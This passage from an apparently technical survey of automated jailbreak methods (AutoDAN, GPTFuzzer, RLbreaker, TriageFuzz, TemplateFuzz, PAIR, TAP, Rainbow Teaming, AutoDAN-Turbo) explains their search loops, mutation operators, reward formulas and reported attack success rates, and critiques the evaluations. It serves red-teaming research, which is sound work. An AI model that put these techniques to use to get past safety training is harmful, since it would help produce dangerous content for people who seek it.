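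2. After five rounds of this, the program runs one round at the sentence level. The fittest 10% of prompts survive unchanged. Pairs of parents swap sentences at up to five points with a probability of 50%, and GPT-4 rewrites each child with a probability of 1%.

A prompt's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^S. Since S is the logarithm of the probability of the desired opening, e^S is that probability. A prompt that makes the opening ten times as likely is therefore ten times as likely to be selected.

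The search stops after 100 iterations, or earlier if refusal matching counts the response as a success. Refusal matching is also one of the two tests used to score the final results.

Liu and colleagues added the parts of AutoDAN one at a time on Llama 2 and measured success by refusal matching:

| Version | ASR on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| Hand-written seed, no search | 2.3% |
| Genetic search from a plain instruction to answer everything | 27.3% |
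| Genetic search from the hand-written seed | 41.5% |
| The same, with GPT-4 rewriting instead of synonym swaps | 56.2% |
| The same, with the word-level search | 60.8% |

The seed helps, but most of the gain comes from searching. It is less clear that the genetic part of the search is responsible, because none of these versions leaves out crossover. The comparison also doesn't include many random rewrites of the seed, which would show how much repeated attempts achieve alone.

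AutoDAN's main selling point was that its prompts were readable. A filter that blocks improbable text cut GCG's success on Llama 2 from 45% to zero but did not affect AutoDAN. However, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, later restricted several attacks to text that passes a similar filter. Against Llama 2, GCG still succeeded on 24% of requests and template-based random search on 63%, while AutoDAN succeeded on none.

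An unrelated method also called *AutoDAN* (2023), released in the same month, uses gradients to write readable prompts from scratch. In AutoDAN-Turbo, a later system, an attacker model builds up a library of strategies.

### AutoDAN's success rate from paper to paper

AutoDAN's reported success rates on Llama 2 range from 0% to 66%. The table includes the figures that Nurlanov and colleagues listed beside RAILS and those from Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 experiment.

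| Source | Requests | Judge | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | Refusal matching | 60.8% | 97.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 0.5% | 89.5% |
| Boreiko and colleagues | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 1% | 67% (Vicuna-13B) |
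| Nurlanov and colleagues | Probably 41 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 2.4% | 90.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Refusal matching | 4% | 100% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Rubric judge | 0% | 64% |

The RAILS row repeats an earlier measurement, and its 2.4% for Llama 2 is almost certainly one success on the 41 standard requests that HarmBench reserves for tuning. Nurlanov and colleagues credit their figures for other attacks to HarmBench and to Boreiko and colleagues, and the AutoDAN figures fit HarmBench. On Llama 2, AutoDAN succeeded on 0.5% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which is one request. It succeeded on none of the standard requests in the test portion, whose percentages fit a total of 159. The one success must therefore be among the other 41, and 1/41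 is 2.4%. The same subtraction gives 37 successes out of 41, or 90.2%, on Vicuna, and it also reproduces the RAILS table's AutoDAN figures for Qwen and Baichuan2.

GPT-4's verdicts in the original paper may be somewhat generous. Liu and colleagues compared their judges with the majority vote of five people on 50 responses to GCG attacks. The people counted 7 responses as successes. GPT-4 counted 12, and its verdicts differed from theirs on 5 responses, so it must have counted all 7 of their successes plus 5 responses they rejected. Refusal matching also counted 7, but its verdicts differed from theirs on 12 responses, so only one of its successes can have been among theirs.

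### What could explain the gap on Llama 2

The judge can't explain most of the gap, because Nguyen and colleagues also used refusal matching and found only two successes in 50 requests. Chance is implausible too, since an attack with a true success rate of 60% would almost never succeed so rarely. The test set probably matters little, because these 50 requests also come from AdvBench. Near-duplicates in the full set could distort the original figure, but hardly by this much.

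Nguyen and colleagues used the same number of steps, crossover rate and mutation rate as the original, but kept 5% of the population as elites instead of 10%.

A weaker seed or rewriting model could account for part of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the open model Mixtral to save money, and Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral too. In the original tests, though, AutoDAN still reached 41.5% with synonym swaps in place of GPT-4's rewriting and 27.3% without the hand-written seed, so neither change alone brought it close to 1%.

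The system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message, is a stronger candidate. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2 without one, while Boreiko and colleagues gave every model Llama 2's safety system prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when Llama 2 has a robust system prompt. They compare the problem to vanishing gradients, presumably because every prompt in the population scores so badly that selection can barely distinguish better prompts from worse ones.

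Results for two other models show how much this prompt may matter. On the same 300 HarmBench requests, the rates reported by Mazeika and colleagues work out at about 84% for Vicuna-13B and 96% for Starling-7B. Boreiko and colleagues adapted the same code and used the same classifier, but got 67% and 69%. The added system prompt is the most obvious difference, although Boreiko and colleagues did not test it separately for AutoDAN.

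It is unclear whether a system prompt also explains the results of Mazeika and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues on Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention one in their list of generation settings. They also sampled the final response at temperature 0.8, so a prompt that worked during the search could fail in the final test. And they adapted the attacks to their own models and computing resources, without aiming to reproduce the original scores. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks from their papers, found that slight mismatches in prompts, control flow or retries can substantially lower an attack's success rate. Separating these causes would require running the original code on Llama 2 with and without the system prompt, and saving the responses for every judge to score.

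### Why Vicuna looks consistent

Most reported success rates on Vicuna are high, even though the tests used different versions of the model. Liu and colleagues attacked a version built on the first Llama, while Mazeika and colleagues attacked version 1.5, built on Llama 2. These high rates are only weak evidence of agreement, because the measured rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored AutoDAN on Vicuna with three judges and got success rates of 100%, 64% and 4%.

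HarmBench's 89.5% and the rubric judge's 64% may differ partly because they use different criteria for success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if the result is wrong, while the rubric also scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

Vicuna also answers many harmful requests without an attack. In the same experiment, plain requests succeeded 30% of the time when judged by refusal matching, 24% by the rubric and 4% by the fine-tuned classifier. AutoDAN therefore improved on a single plain query by 70, 40 and 0 points, respectively.

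In HarmBench, AutoDAN succeeded 97.5% of the time on Zephyr-7B, the highest rate of any attack on that model, but plain requests already succeeded 83% of the time. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, AutoDAN succeeded 10.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for PAIR.

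## GPTFuzzer: mutating hand-written templates

GPTFuzzer searches for templates that work on many requests and needs only the target model's replies, whereas AutoDAN evolves a separate prompt for each request and needs the model's probabilities to compare candidates. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) bases its design on fuzzing, a standard way of finding software bugs.

### From software bugs to jailbreaks

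A fuzzer feeds a program many random or partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Barton Miller and colleagues proposed the technique in 1990. Later fuzzers such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) keep a pool of seeds, which are inputs worth modifying. They pick a seed, change it, run the program on the result and repeat. AFL also tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. An input that reaches new code joins the pool even if it caused no crash, because a further change to it may expose a bug.

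GPTFuzzer uses the same loop with different parts:

| Part | Software fuzzer | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Sample inputs | 77 hand-written jailbreak templates |
| Mutation | Random changes to the data | A language model rewrites the template |
| Sign of success | A crash | A judge classifies the reply as harmful |
| What joins the pool | Inputs that crash the program or reach new code | Templates that succeed on at least one request |

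The analogy is weakest in the last row. AFL can detect when an input gets further into the program even if it doesn't cause a crash, but GPTFuzzer has no such measure of progress when the model refuses.

The 77 templates come from an existing collection of jailbreaks shared online. Yu and colleagues kept those with a slot for any request and rewrote each one that needed several turns as a single message.

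Five operators mutate the templates:

- Generate writes a new template in a similar style with different content.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds sentences at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses long sentences.
- Rephrase rewords every sentence and keeps the meaning.

GPT-3.5 carries out all five operators at a sampling temperature of 1, so that the same operator can turn the same template into many different ones. Expand adds text only at the beginning because GPT-3.5 was bad at inserting it elsewhere. When Yu and colleagues scored such insertions by hand from 0 to 3, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.23 and GPT-4 1.96. They still chose GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 took almost three times as long and was only slightly better at most of the other operations.

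GPTFuzzer's judge is RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on hand-labelled responses. Its labels matched human labels on about 96% of a validation set. It should accept any response that provides the forbidden content, even with a warning attached. A response that plays the role in the template but withholds the content counts as a refusal.

### Choosing which template to mutate

Some templates work much better than others, so GPTFuzzer should mutate the good ones more often. It should also keep trying the rest, because a template that has failed twice may only have been unlucky. The Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rule balances these aims by giving each seed a score and picking the highest:

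score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of rounds played, n is the number of times the program has chosen this seed, and c sets how much weight to give to seeds it has rarely tried.

Suppose 100 rounds have passed and c is 0.5:

| Seed | Average reward | Times chosen | Bonus for being little tried | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
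| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.76 | 1.06 |

The program picks B, although A's average reward per try is twice as high. If B keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks with each attempt and the program returns to A.

UCB can still spend too long on an early success and its descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore designed MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the templates in a tree, with the hand-written seeds at the top and each successful mutant below its parent. To choose a template, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best UCB-style score. Afterwards it updates the average reward of every template along the path.

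Ordinary tree search continues until it reaches a template with no offspring, so it would stop selecting a good template for mutation as soon as that template had one successful mutant. To fix this, MCTS-Explore has a small chance, p, of stopping at each step and mutating the template it has reached.

The second change discourages long family lines. When a mutant succeeds, the program reduces its reward according to the length of the path:

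adjusted reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The minimum, β, ensures that a success always earns something. In *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same work, α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and p is 0.1. With these settings, a mutant that works on 70% of requests earns 0.4 on a path of three nodes and 0.2 on a path of six. Because of the minimum, a mutant that works on only 1% of requests also earns 0.2. Far enough down the tree, an excellent template therefore earns the same reward as a nearly useless one. This is a crude way to keep the search varied, but it pushes the program back towards shorter branches.

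### Results on Llama 2

Yu and colleagues first measured how well the 77 templates worked without mutation. They tried each one on 100 requests, with the target models set to always output the most likely token.

| Target model | Best template | Best five templates | Average number of templates that work on a request | Templates that never work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 57.1 | 1 |
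| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 99% | 100% | 22.4 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 47% | 0.96 | 47 |

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 left little room for improvement, so the main experiments target Llama 2. Comparing the GPT-3.5 row with results on the earlier March 2023 version shows the effect of a model update. On that version, an average of 51.6 templates worked on each request.

In one of two kinds of experiment on Llama 2, GPTFuzzer looked for reusable templates by trying each new template on all 100 requests. The reward was the share of requests that succeeded, which gave the search a graded score even though each reply only got a yes or no. The budget was 50,000 queries, enough for 500 templates.

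In the other, GPTFuzzer worked on one request at a time, using up to 500 queries for each and stopping at the first success. It attacked only the 46 requests on which all 77 human-written templates had failed.

| Seeds | Best template, 100 requests | Best five, 100 requests | Resistant requests answered | Average queries per resistant request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human templates, no fuzzing | 20% | 47% | 0 of 46 | – |
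| All 77 | 60% | 87% | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 47% | 90% | 45 of 46 | 106 |
| The five best | 57% | 96% | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| The 47 that had never worked | 53% | 93% | 21 of 46 | 359 |

Attacks on single requests need far fewer queries when they start from good seeds. With the five best seeds, GPTFuzzer needed about 22 queries to get an answer to a request on which every human-written template had failed. The choice of seeds mattered much less in the search for reusable templates, where seeds that had never worked as jailbreaks did about as well as the others.

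Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger budget. The rule for joining the pool may also matter. A template joins only after it succeeds, and an attack on a single request ends at the first success. If each attack starts with a fresh pool, no new template is ever mutated further. All rewards are then zero until the attack ends, so the selection rule can only try the seeds in turn, and every success is one mutation away from a human-written template. With 100 requests at once, a template that works on any of them joins the pool, and later mutations can build on it.

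The later version repeated each experiment five times and used a harder test set of 100 requests on which all 77 templates had failed against both Llama-2-7B and a newer GPT-3.5. Attacking one request at a time, the fuzzer succeeded on 90% of them against Llama 2, averaging 345 queries, and on about 97% against GPT-3.5, averaging 225. Its best reusable template worked on 58% of the requests against Llama 2, and its best five on 85%.

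Those last figures are almost the same as the 60% and 87% on the original requests, although human-written templates had already succeeded on 54 of the originals and on none of the new ones. So "resistant" seems to mean only that 77 particular templates failed on a request, which is weak evidence that a new template would fail too.

### What the top-1 success rate means

Yu and colleagues call the success rate of the best template top-1 ASR. GPTFuzzer found that template by trying about 500 of them on the same 100 requests and picking the most successful afterwards, so "top-1" does not mean a single attempt. Top-5 ASR counts a request as a success if any of the five best templates works on it. It resembles ASR@5, except that the attacker has already used 50,000 queries to choose the five.

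Picking the best template after testing also inflates its score. If 500 unrelated templates each worked on exactly half of all possible requests, the highest-scoring one would probably reach about 65% on a sample of 100 by chance. GPTFuzzer's templates are related and differ in quality, so the effect may be smaller in practice, but it still raises the score.

Testing the chosen templates on new requests removes this bias, and Yu and colleagues did so in their transfer experiment. They ran the fuzzer against GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together for 80,000 queries, adding a new template to the pool only if it succeeded at least once on each model. They then tried the five best templates on another 100 requests from the same sources, against these three models and others not used in the search.

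At least one of the five templates worked on every new request against Vicuna, Baichuan-13B and GPT-3.5. The rate was around 80% on Llama-2-70B, over 90% on Claude 2 and over 60% on GPT-4. These figures are more informative than the 60% and 87% on Llama 2, because the requests played no part in selecting the templates. They also show the method's main attraction, which is that an attacker who has run the query-intensive search once needs only one to five queries for each new request.

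In the 2024 version, the best single template worked on more than 40% of new requests against eight of twelve models not used in the search. The fuzzer did worst on Gemini 1.0, and Yu and colleagues suggest Google had probably tested that model heavily against attacks before releasing it.

### Which parts do the work

Both versions tested other ways of choosing seeds on Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives the success rates of the best template and of the best five.

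| Seed selection | 2023 version | 2024 version, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% / 55% | 34% / 56% |
| Each seed in turn | 29% / 59% | 29% / 57% |
| UCB | 55% / 81% | 54% / 82% |
| Ordinary tree search | Not tested | 50% / 78% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

With random selection, 50,000 queries raised the success rate of the best five templates only from 47% to 55%, so mutation achieves little unless the program favours templates that have done well. UCB provides most of the benefit of favouring them. In the repeated experiments, MCTS-Explore scored three or four percentage points higher than UCB, which is about one standard deviation between runs. It beat ordinary tree search more clearly, by seven or eight points.

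In the 2023 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues tested the operators by running the fuzzer with only one. In the 2024 version, they removed one and kept the other four.

| Operator | Used alone (2023) | Removed (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 37% / 55% | 54% / 82% |
| Crossover | 47% / 72% | 52% / 79% |
| Expand | 39% / 65% | 51% / 80% |
| Shorten | 23% / 49% | 55% / 83% |
| Rephrase | 32% / 59% | 56% / 84% |
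| All five operators | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

No single operator performs nearly as well as the full set, but the fuzzer does almost as well with any one of them removed. Removing Shorten or Rephrase lowers the score by at most three points, which is within the variation between runs. Having a variety of operators seems to matter more than having any particular one.

Crossover and Expand had the strongest results in both tests and produced about half of the new templates. Yu and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may be more vulnerable to long templates, but they did not test this directly.

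### The limits its authors admit

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer depends on human-written seeds. Having few seeds is a bigger problem than having weak ones. Against GPT-3.5, the fuzzer started from the three templates that had never worked and produced a template that worked on all 100 requests. Against Vicuna, only one template had never worked. Starting from that template alone, the fuzzer's best mutant worked on about 40% of requests, while the best human-written template had worked on 99%.

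For the 2024 version, the researchers chose requests on which all 77 templates had failed, partly to show that the fuzzer relies very little on human templates. The experiment can't show this, because the fuzzer still started from all 77, and a template that fails on these requests may contain a trick that works on other requests. *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer designed to work without hand-written templates.

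The new templates often share phrases and structures with the templates they derive from, so the fuzzer seldom finds a different kind of attack. Its results are strong evidence that safety training against known templates does not cover close variants, but weaker evidence about weaknesses that nobody has yet written a template for. The request itself also stays unchanged inside the template, so a filter for alarming keywords could block many of the prompts.

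The last limit is the number of queries the fuzzer sends. A provider can notice hundreds of refused requests from one account and block the account. The queries themselves cost little. In the 2024 experiments, a success on a single request used 64,000 to 83,000 tokens, which cost five or six cents at OpenAI's prices.

### RLbreaker: learning which operator to use

GPTFuzzer learns which templates to mutate but picks the operator at random. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*, trained a small neural network to make that choice. Their system, RLbreaker, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow them. The network reads a numerical summary of the current prompt and gives each of GPTFuzzer's five operators a probability. RLbreaker applies an operator, queries the target model and computes

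reward = cos(E(response), E(reference answer))

E is an embedding model, as in Open Sesame's fitness score. RLbreaker compares the reply with a complete answer from a model without safety training, rather than with an agreeing opening as Open Sesame does, so a reply that agrees and then changes the subject should score lower. RLbreaker mutates a template up to five times before switching to another.

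Chen and colleagues trained the network on 40% of the AdvBench requests and tested it on the rest, with GPT-4 as judge. RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer could each make at most 10,000 queries for training and testing combined.

| Target model | RLbreaker | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 52.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.9% | 10.3% |

GPTFuzzer had two disadvantages in this comparison. Its budget was a fifth of the 50,000 queries in its original experiment, and it used Llama-2-7B to mutate templates, while RLbreaker used GPT-3.5. The mutation model may not matter much, since RLbreaker did about as well with Llama-2-7B.

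GPTFuzzer's 10.3% on GPT-3.5 is still hard to reconcile with the 2024 version of GPTFuzzer, whose best five templates succeeded on 93% of requests against a later GPT-3.5. The target's age would explain the lower result only if OpenAI had made the later model easier to jailbreak. The two tests also used different requests, budgets and judges.

A better test of whether learning which operator to use helps is to replace RLbreaker's trained network with random choices. This noticeably lowered the success rate on both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The result supports learning the choice, provided that the random version also started from the templates RLbreaker had produced during training. Otherwise, part of the drop comes from worse starting templates.

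Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for guided search, but it shows only that repeating guesses wastes steps. To find one square in an n × n grid, a program that checks each square in order needs at most n² steps, while random guessing needs about 3n² steps to have a 95% chance. The extra steps come from guessing the same squares repeatedly, and a random search that never repeated a guess would also finish within n² steps. The argument also fits GPTFuzzer poorly, because GPTFuzzer uses feedback to choose its seeds.

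### TriageFuzz: changing the words that trigger refusal

TriageFuzz aims to reduce the number of queries. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), a different group from RLbreaker's, argue that most mutations are wasted because only a few words in a prompt cause the refusal. They also found that different models largely refuse the same prompts. When they used the middle layers of different models to estimate the tendency to refuse each prompt, the resulting rankings often had correlations close to 0.9.

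An attacker can therefore study refusal on an open model and use the results against a closed one. TriageFuzz runs such a model locally, as a surrogate for the target, and repeats three steps:

1. It uses the surrogate's internal attention weights to estimate how much each token contributes to refusal.
2. An attacker model groups the highest-scoring tokens into one to three phrases. It rewrites those phrases and changes the surrounding text only as much as grammar and logic require.
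3. If the target refuses every new version, a small classifier estimates from the surrogate's internal state how strongly each one invites refusal. Versions with lower scores get more of the next round's mutations.

The third step ranks prompts that have all failed, which GPTFuzzer cannot do. Suppose three refused prompts have refusal scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and there are ten mutations to share among them. TriageFuzz weights each prompt by e^(−score/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours low scores. With τ at 0.3, the prompts get one, two and seven mutations.

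The tests used HarmBench requests and MD-Judge, a classifier trained to detect unsafe responses. All queries to the target counted towards the budget. The table gives success rates within 25 queries per request for five of the nine targets.

| Target model | GPTFuzzer | Better of PAIR and TAP | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 36.5% | 74.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0% | 48.5% | 88.0% |
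| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 76.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 28.0% | 80.5% |

On Gemma-7B, TriageFuzz reached 90% after 18 queries, while the best of the other attacks needed 62.

The gap between TriageFuzz and GPTFuzzer partly reflects the choice of budget. GPTFuzzer saves queries by finding templates that work on many requests, and if it starts afresh with 77 seeds, it can't try each of them once in 25 queries. PAIR and TAP are fairer comparisons because they are built to attack one request at a time. TriageFuzz also borrows PAIR's instructions for its attacker model, so its lead over PAIR is better evidence that the added guidance helps. A version of TriageFuzz that rewrote randomly chosen parts of the prompt was less successful at every budget from 10 to 25 queries, which also suggests that the guidance helps.

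Chen and colleagues name two limits. TriageFuzz needs computing power to run a surrogate, which the query count leaves out, and the success rates rely on an automatic judge. They argue that the judge's mistakes should not affect the ranking of attacks, because the same judge scored them all. This holds only if the judge is wrong equally often for each attack. TriageFuzz rewrites the most sensitive phrases in a request, while GPTFuzzer leaves the request intact, so TriageFuzz may more often get an answer that is unsafe but doesn't answer the original request.

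### TemplateFuzz: a different kind of template

In *TemplateFuzz*, "template" refers instead to the chat template. A chat model receives a conversation as one long string of text, and the chat template is the format that marks who wrote each part. Its five elements are the system message, the earlier messages, labels for each speaker, markers that separate the messages, and a cue for the model to begin its reply. Safety training normally uses this format, so a model may behave less safely when the format changes.

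Earlier work showed that removing the format altogether can jailbreak a model, but the model may then produce repetitive nonsense. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make smaller changes, with one mutation rule for each of the five elements. They test every new format on a set of harmful requests and on a set of ordinary questions, to check whether the model can still answer the ordinary ones correctly.

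The search extends GPTFuzzer's. It uses a version of MCTS-Explore that adds a format to the tree only if its success rate is above average and it barely affects the model's accuracy. It also removes branches that have stopped improving. Like RLbreaker, it learns which mutations to use, but with a simpler method based on UCB:

score = c₁ × success rate + (1 − c₁) × accuracy + c₂ √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the program has used the rule. The program picks each rule with probability proportional to its score.

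On AdvBench, TemplateFuzz had an average success rate of 98.2% across twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell by an average of 1.1%, compared with over 9.5% for the earlier method. The accuracy test is a useful addition because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that also makes the model's answers worse.

The 98.2% figure applies when the attacker can edit the format, which usually means running the model on their own hardware. Someone who can do that also has the weights and could remove the safety training in other ways. The result therefore shows how heavily safety training depends on the format, but it is weaker evidence about the risk from a hosted model. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that works through ordinary prompts on five commercial models whose format they could not change. It succeeded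 80% to 100% of the time.

TemplateFuzz judges responses with a list of phrases, which Shen and colleagues revised until it agreed with GPTFuzzer's model-based judge on more than 90% of responses. The list may therefore repeat that judge's mistakes, and it may make others where the two disagree. The phrases include signs of agreement such as "sure", but the experiments with GCG had already shown that a model can begin that way and still give no useful answer.

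## Attacker models that rewrite prompts and store strategies

GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite its templates but doesn't give that model the target's responses. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), an attacker model revises the prompt based on each response. Both date from 2023 and remain the usual baselines for attacks with text-only access. Later systems also store what worked so they can use it in attacks on other requests. Some researchers describe this as discovering jailbreak strategies, which could mean finding a new wording, a new combination of known approaches, or a new kind of approach.

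### PAIR: revising the prompt after each failure

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt for the request.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. If the attack has failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a new prompt.

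The attacker model keeps the whole history of attempts, but the target gets each prompt in a new conversation.

PAIR runs many of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. Chao and colleagues chose 30 streams of up to three rounds because most successes came in the first or second round. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with Mixtral as the attacker. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2-7B, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% against Claude 2.1. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4, while GCG used about 256,000 evaluations per request.

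A less capable attacker model sometimes worked better. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests with GPT-3.5 as the attacker and 78% with the much smaller Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered and that the model was harder to keep to the required output format.

The attacker model also starts with a lot of human help. The researchers wrote three sets of instructions, based on role-play, appeals to logic and appeals to authority. Each set includes example prompts and explains why they might work. The role-play instructions alone produced 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. Removing the examples lowered the success rate from 93% to 76% and made the prompts less inventive. Removing the written assessment lowered it to 87%, but this may be chance, since the full version scored 93% in this comparison and 88% in the main results. PAIR therefore finds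 new wordings, mostly for an approach that people had given it.

### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses in PAIR. PAIR's streams start from the same conversation history, so many of the opening prompts were nearly identical. Most of the attacker model's prompts also drifted off topic, so even a full answer to them would not have answered the original request.

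TAP arranges its attempts in a tree and repeats these steps for up to ten rounds:

1. The attacker model writes four revisions of every surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model discards the revisions that no longer ask for the same information as the request.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores for the next round.

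These settings allow up to 400 queries per request, but TAP usually needs far fewer. Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on the 50-request subset of AdvBench. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows results for five of the nine targets.

| Target model | TAP: ASR | TAP: average queries | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
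| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

These averages include failed attacks, while Chao and colleagues averaged only the successful ones. PAIR failed on every request against Llama 2 and used an average of exactly 60 queries, so 60 was evidently its limit in this test. TAP used almost twice as many queries on Claude 3 Opus, so part of its lead there may come from a higher query limit.

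Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each new part of TAP in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without the off-topic filter, the success rate fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can get high scores and displace useful ones from the ten prompts that TAP keeps.

With one revision per prompt instead of four, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times for each request. This comparison may exaggerate the value of branching, because with only one revision, a single off-topic prompt ends the search. The average of 33 queries per request implies that the unsuccessful searches lasted fewer than two queries each, so the version without branching rarely refined its prompts.

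Like PAIR, TAP gives its attacker model examples, with explanations of why they are likely to work. It searches more efficiently than PAIR, but the result is still a new wording.

### Keeping what works

PAIR and TAP start afresh with every request. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead builds up an archive of prompts, arranged in a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role-play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

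In each iteration, the program takes a prompt from the archive and chooses a different cell, favouring those with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and style, so a prompt about one kind of crime can be the starting point for a prompt about another. If the result is not too similar to the original, the target answers it. A judge model then compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

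After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 98% against Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. These are percentages of prompts rather than requests, and the program could choose any harmful request that fitted a cell.

Fixed requests were much harder. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for JailbreakBench's 100 requests and sampled four responses to each prompt, apparently from Llama-2-7B. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests according to the classifier Llama Guard, but on only 7 according to JailbreakBench's own classifier. PAIR, with the same model writing its prompts, succeeded on 11 and 1. Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges, but the counts varied more between judges than between attacks.

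A high success rate can also hide a lack of variety in the archive. When the researchers removed the similarity check, the share of prompts that worked on Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but the program reused effective prompts across many cells.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, store strategies as well as prompts. The system shares a name and a first author with AutoDAN, but it does not use a genetic algorithm and needs only the target's text. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that raises the score of the response when added to a prompt. The library grows in three steps:

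1. An attacker model tries to jailbreak a set of requests. A scorer model rates each response, and the program logs every prompt, response and score.
2. The program draws two attempts from the log. If one scored higher than the other, a summariser model compares the prompts and writes a name and a short definition for what the better one did differently.
3. The program stores the definition, the better prompt and the gain in score. It files them under an embedding of the response to the weaker prompt.

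The system files each strategy under the response that preceded it, because a change that helped after one kind of refusal may help again after a similar one. Its first attempt at a new request uses no strategy. It then finds the stored responses most similar to the one it received and picks the strategies filed under them that had the largest gains.

The size of the gain determines what the attacker model does next. If the best strategy gained more than 5 points, the attacker model uses it. If the best gain was between 2 and 5, it may combine all the strategies in that range. If every gain was below 2, it avoids those strategies and tries something else. For example, if the three retrieved strategies had gained 4, 3 and 1 points, the attacker model would work with the first two and ignore the third.

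Two prompts can differ in many ways, so a stored definition is only the summariser's guess about which difference mattered.

On HarmBench's 400 text requests, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 57.7% across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. The 74.3% improvement the paper reports is relative to Rainbow Teaming's rate, and the absolute difference is 24.6 percentage points. AutoDAN-Turbo had built much of its strategy library on the same 400 requests, but this seems to have made little difference, since its success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other sets. It almost always failed against some targets, including Claude 2.1, where its success rate was 1.6%.

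AutoDAN-Turbo's success depends on the attacker model as well as the strategy library. Liu and colleagues gave different attacker models the same fixed library of 21 strategies. Against Llama-3-70B, the success rate was 41.3% with Llama-2-7B as the attacker and 58.8% with Llama-3-70B itself.

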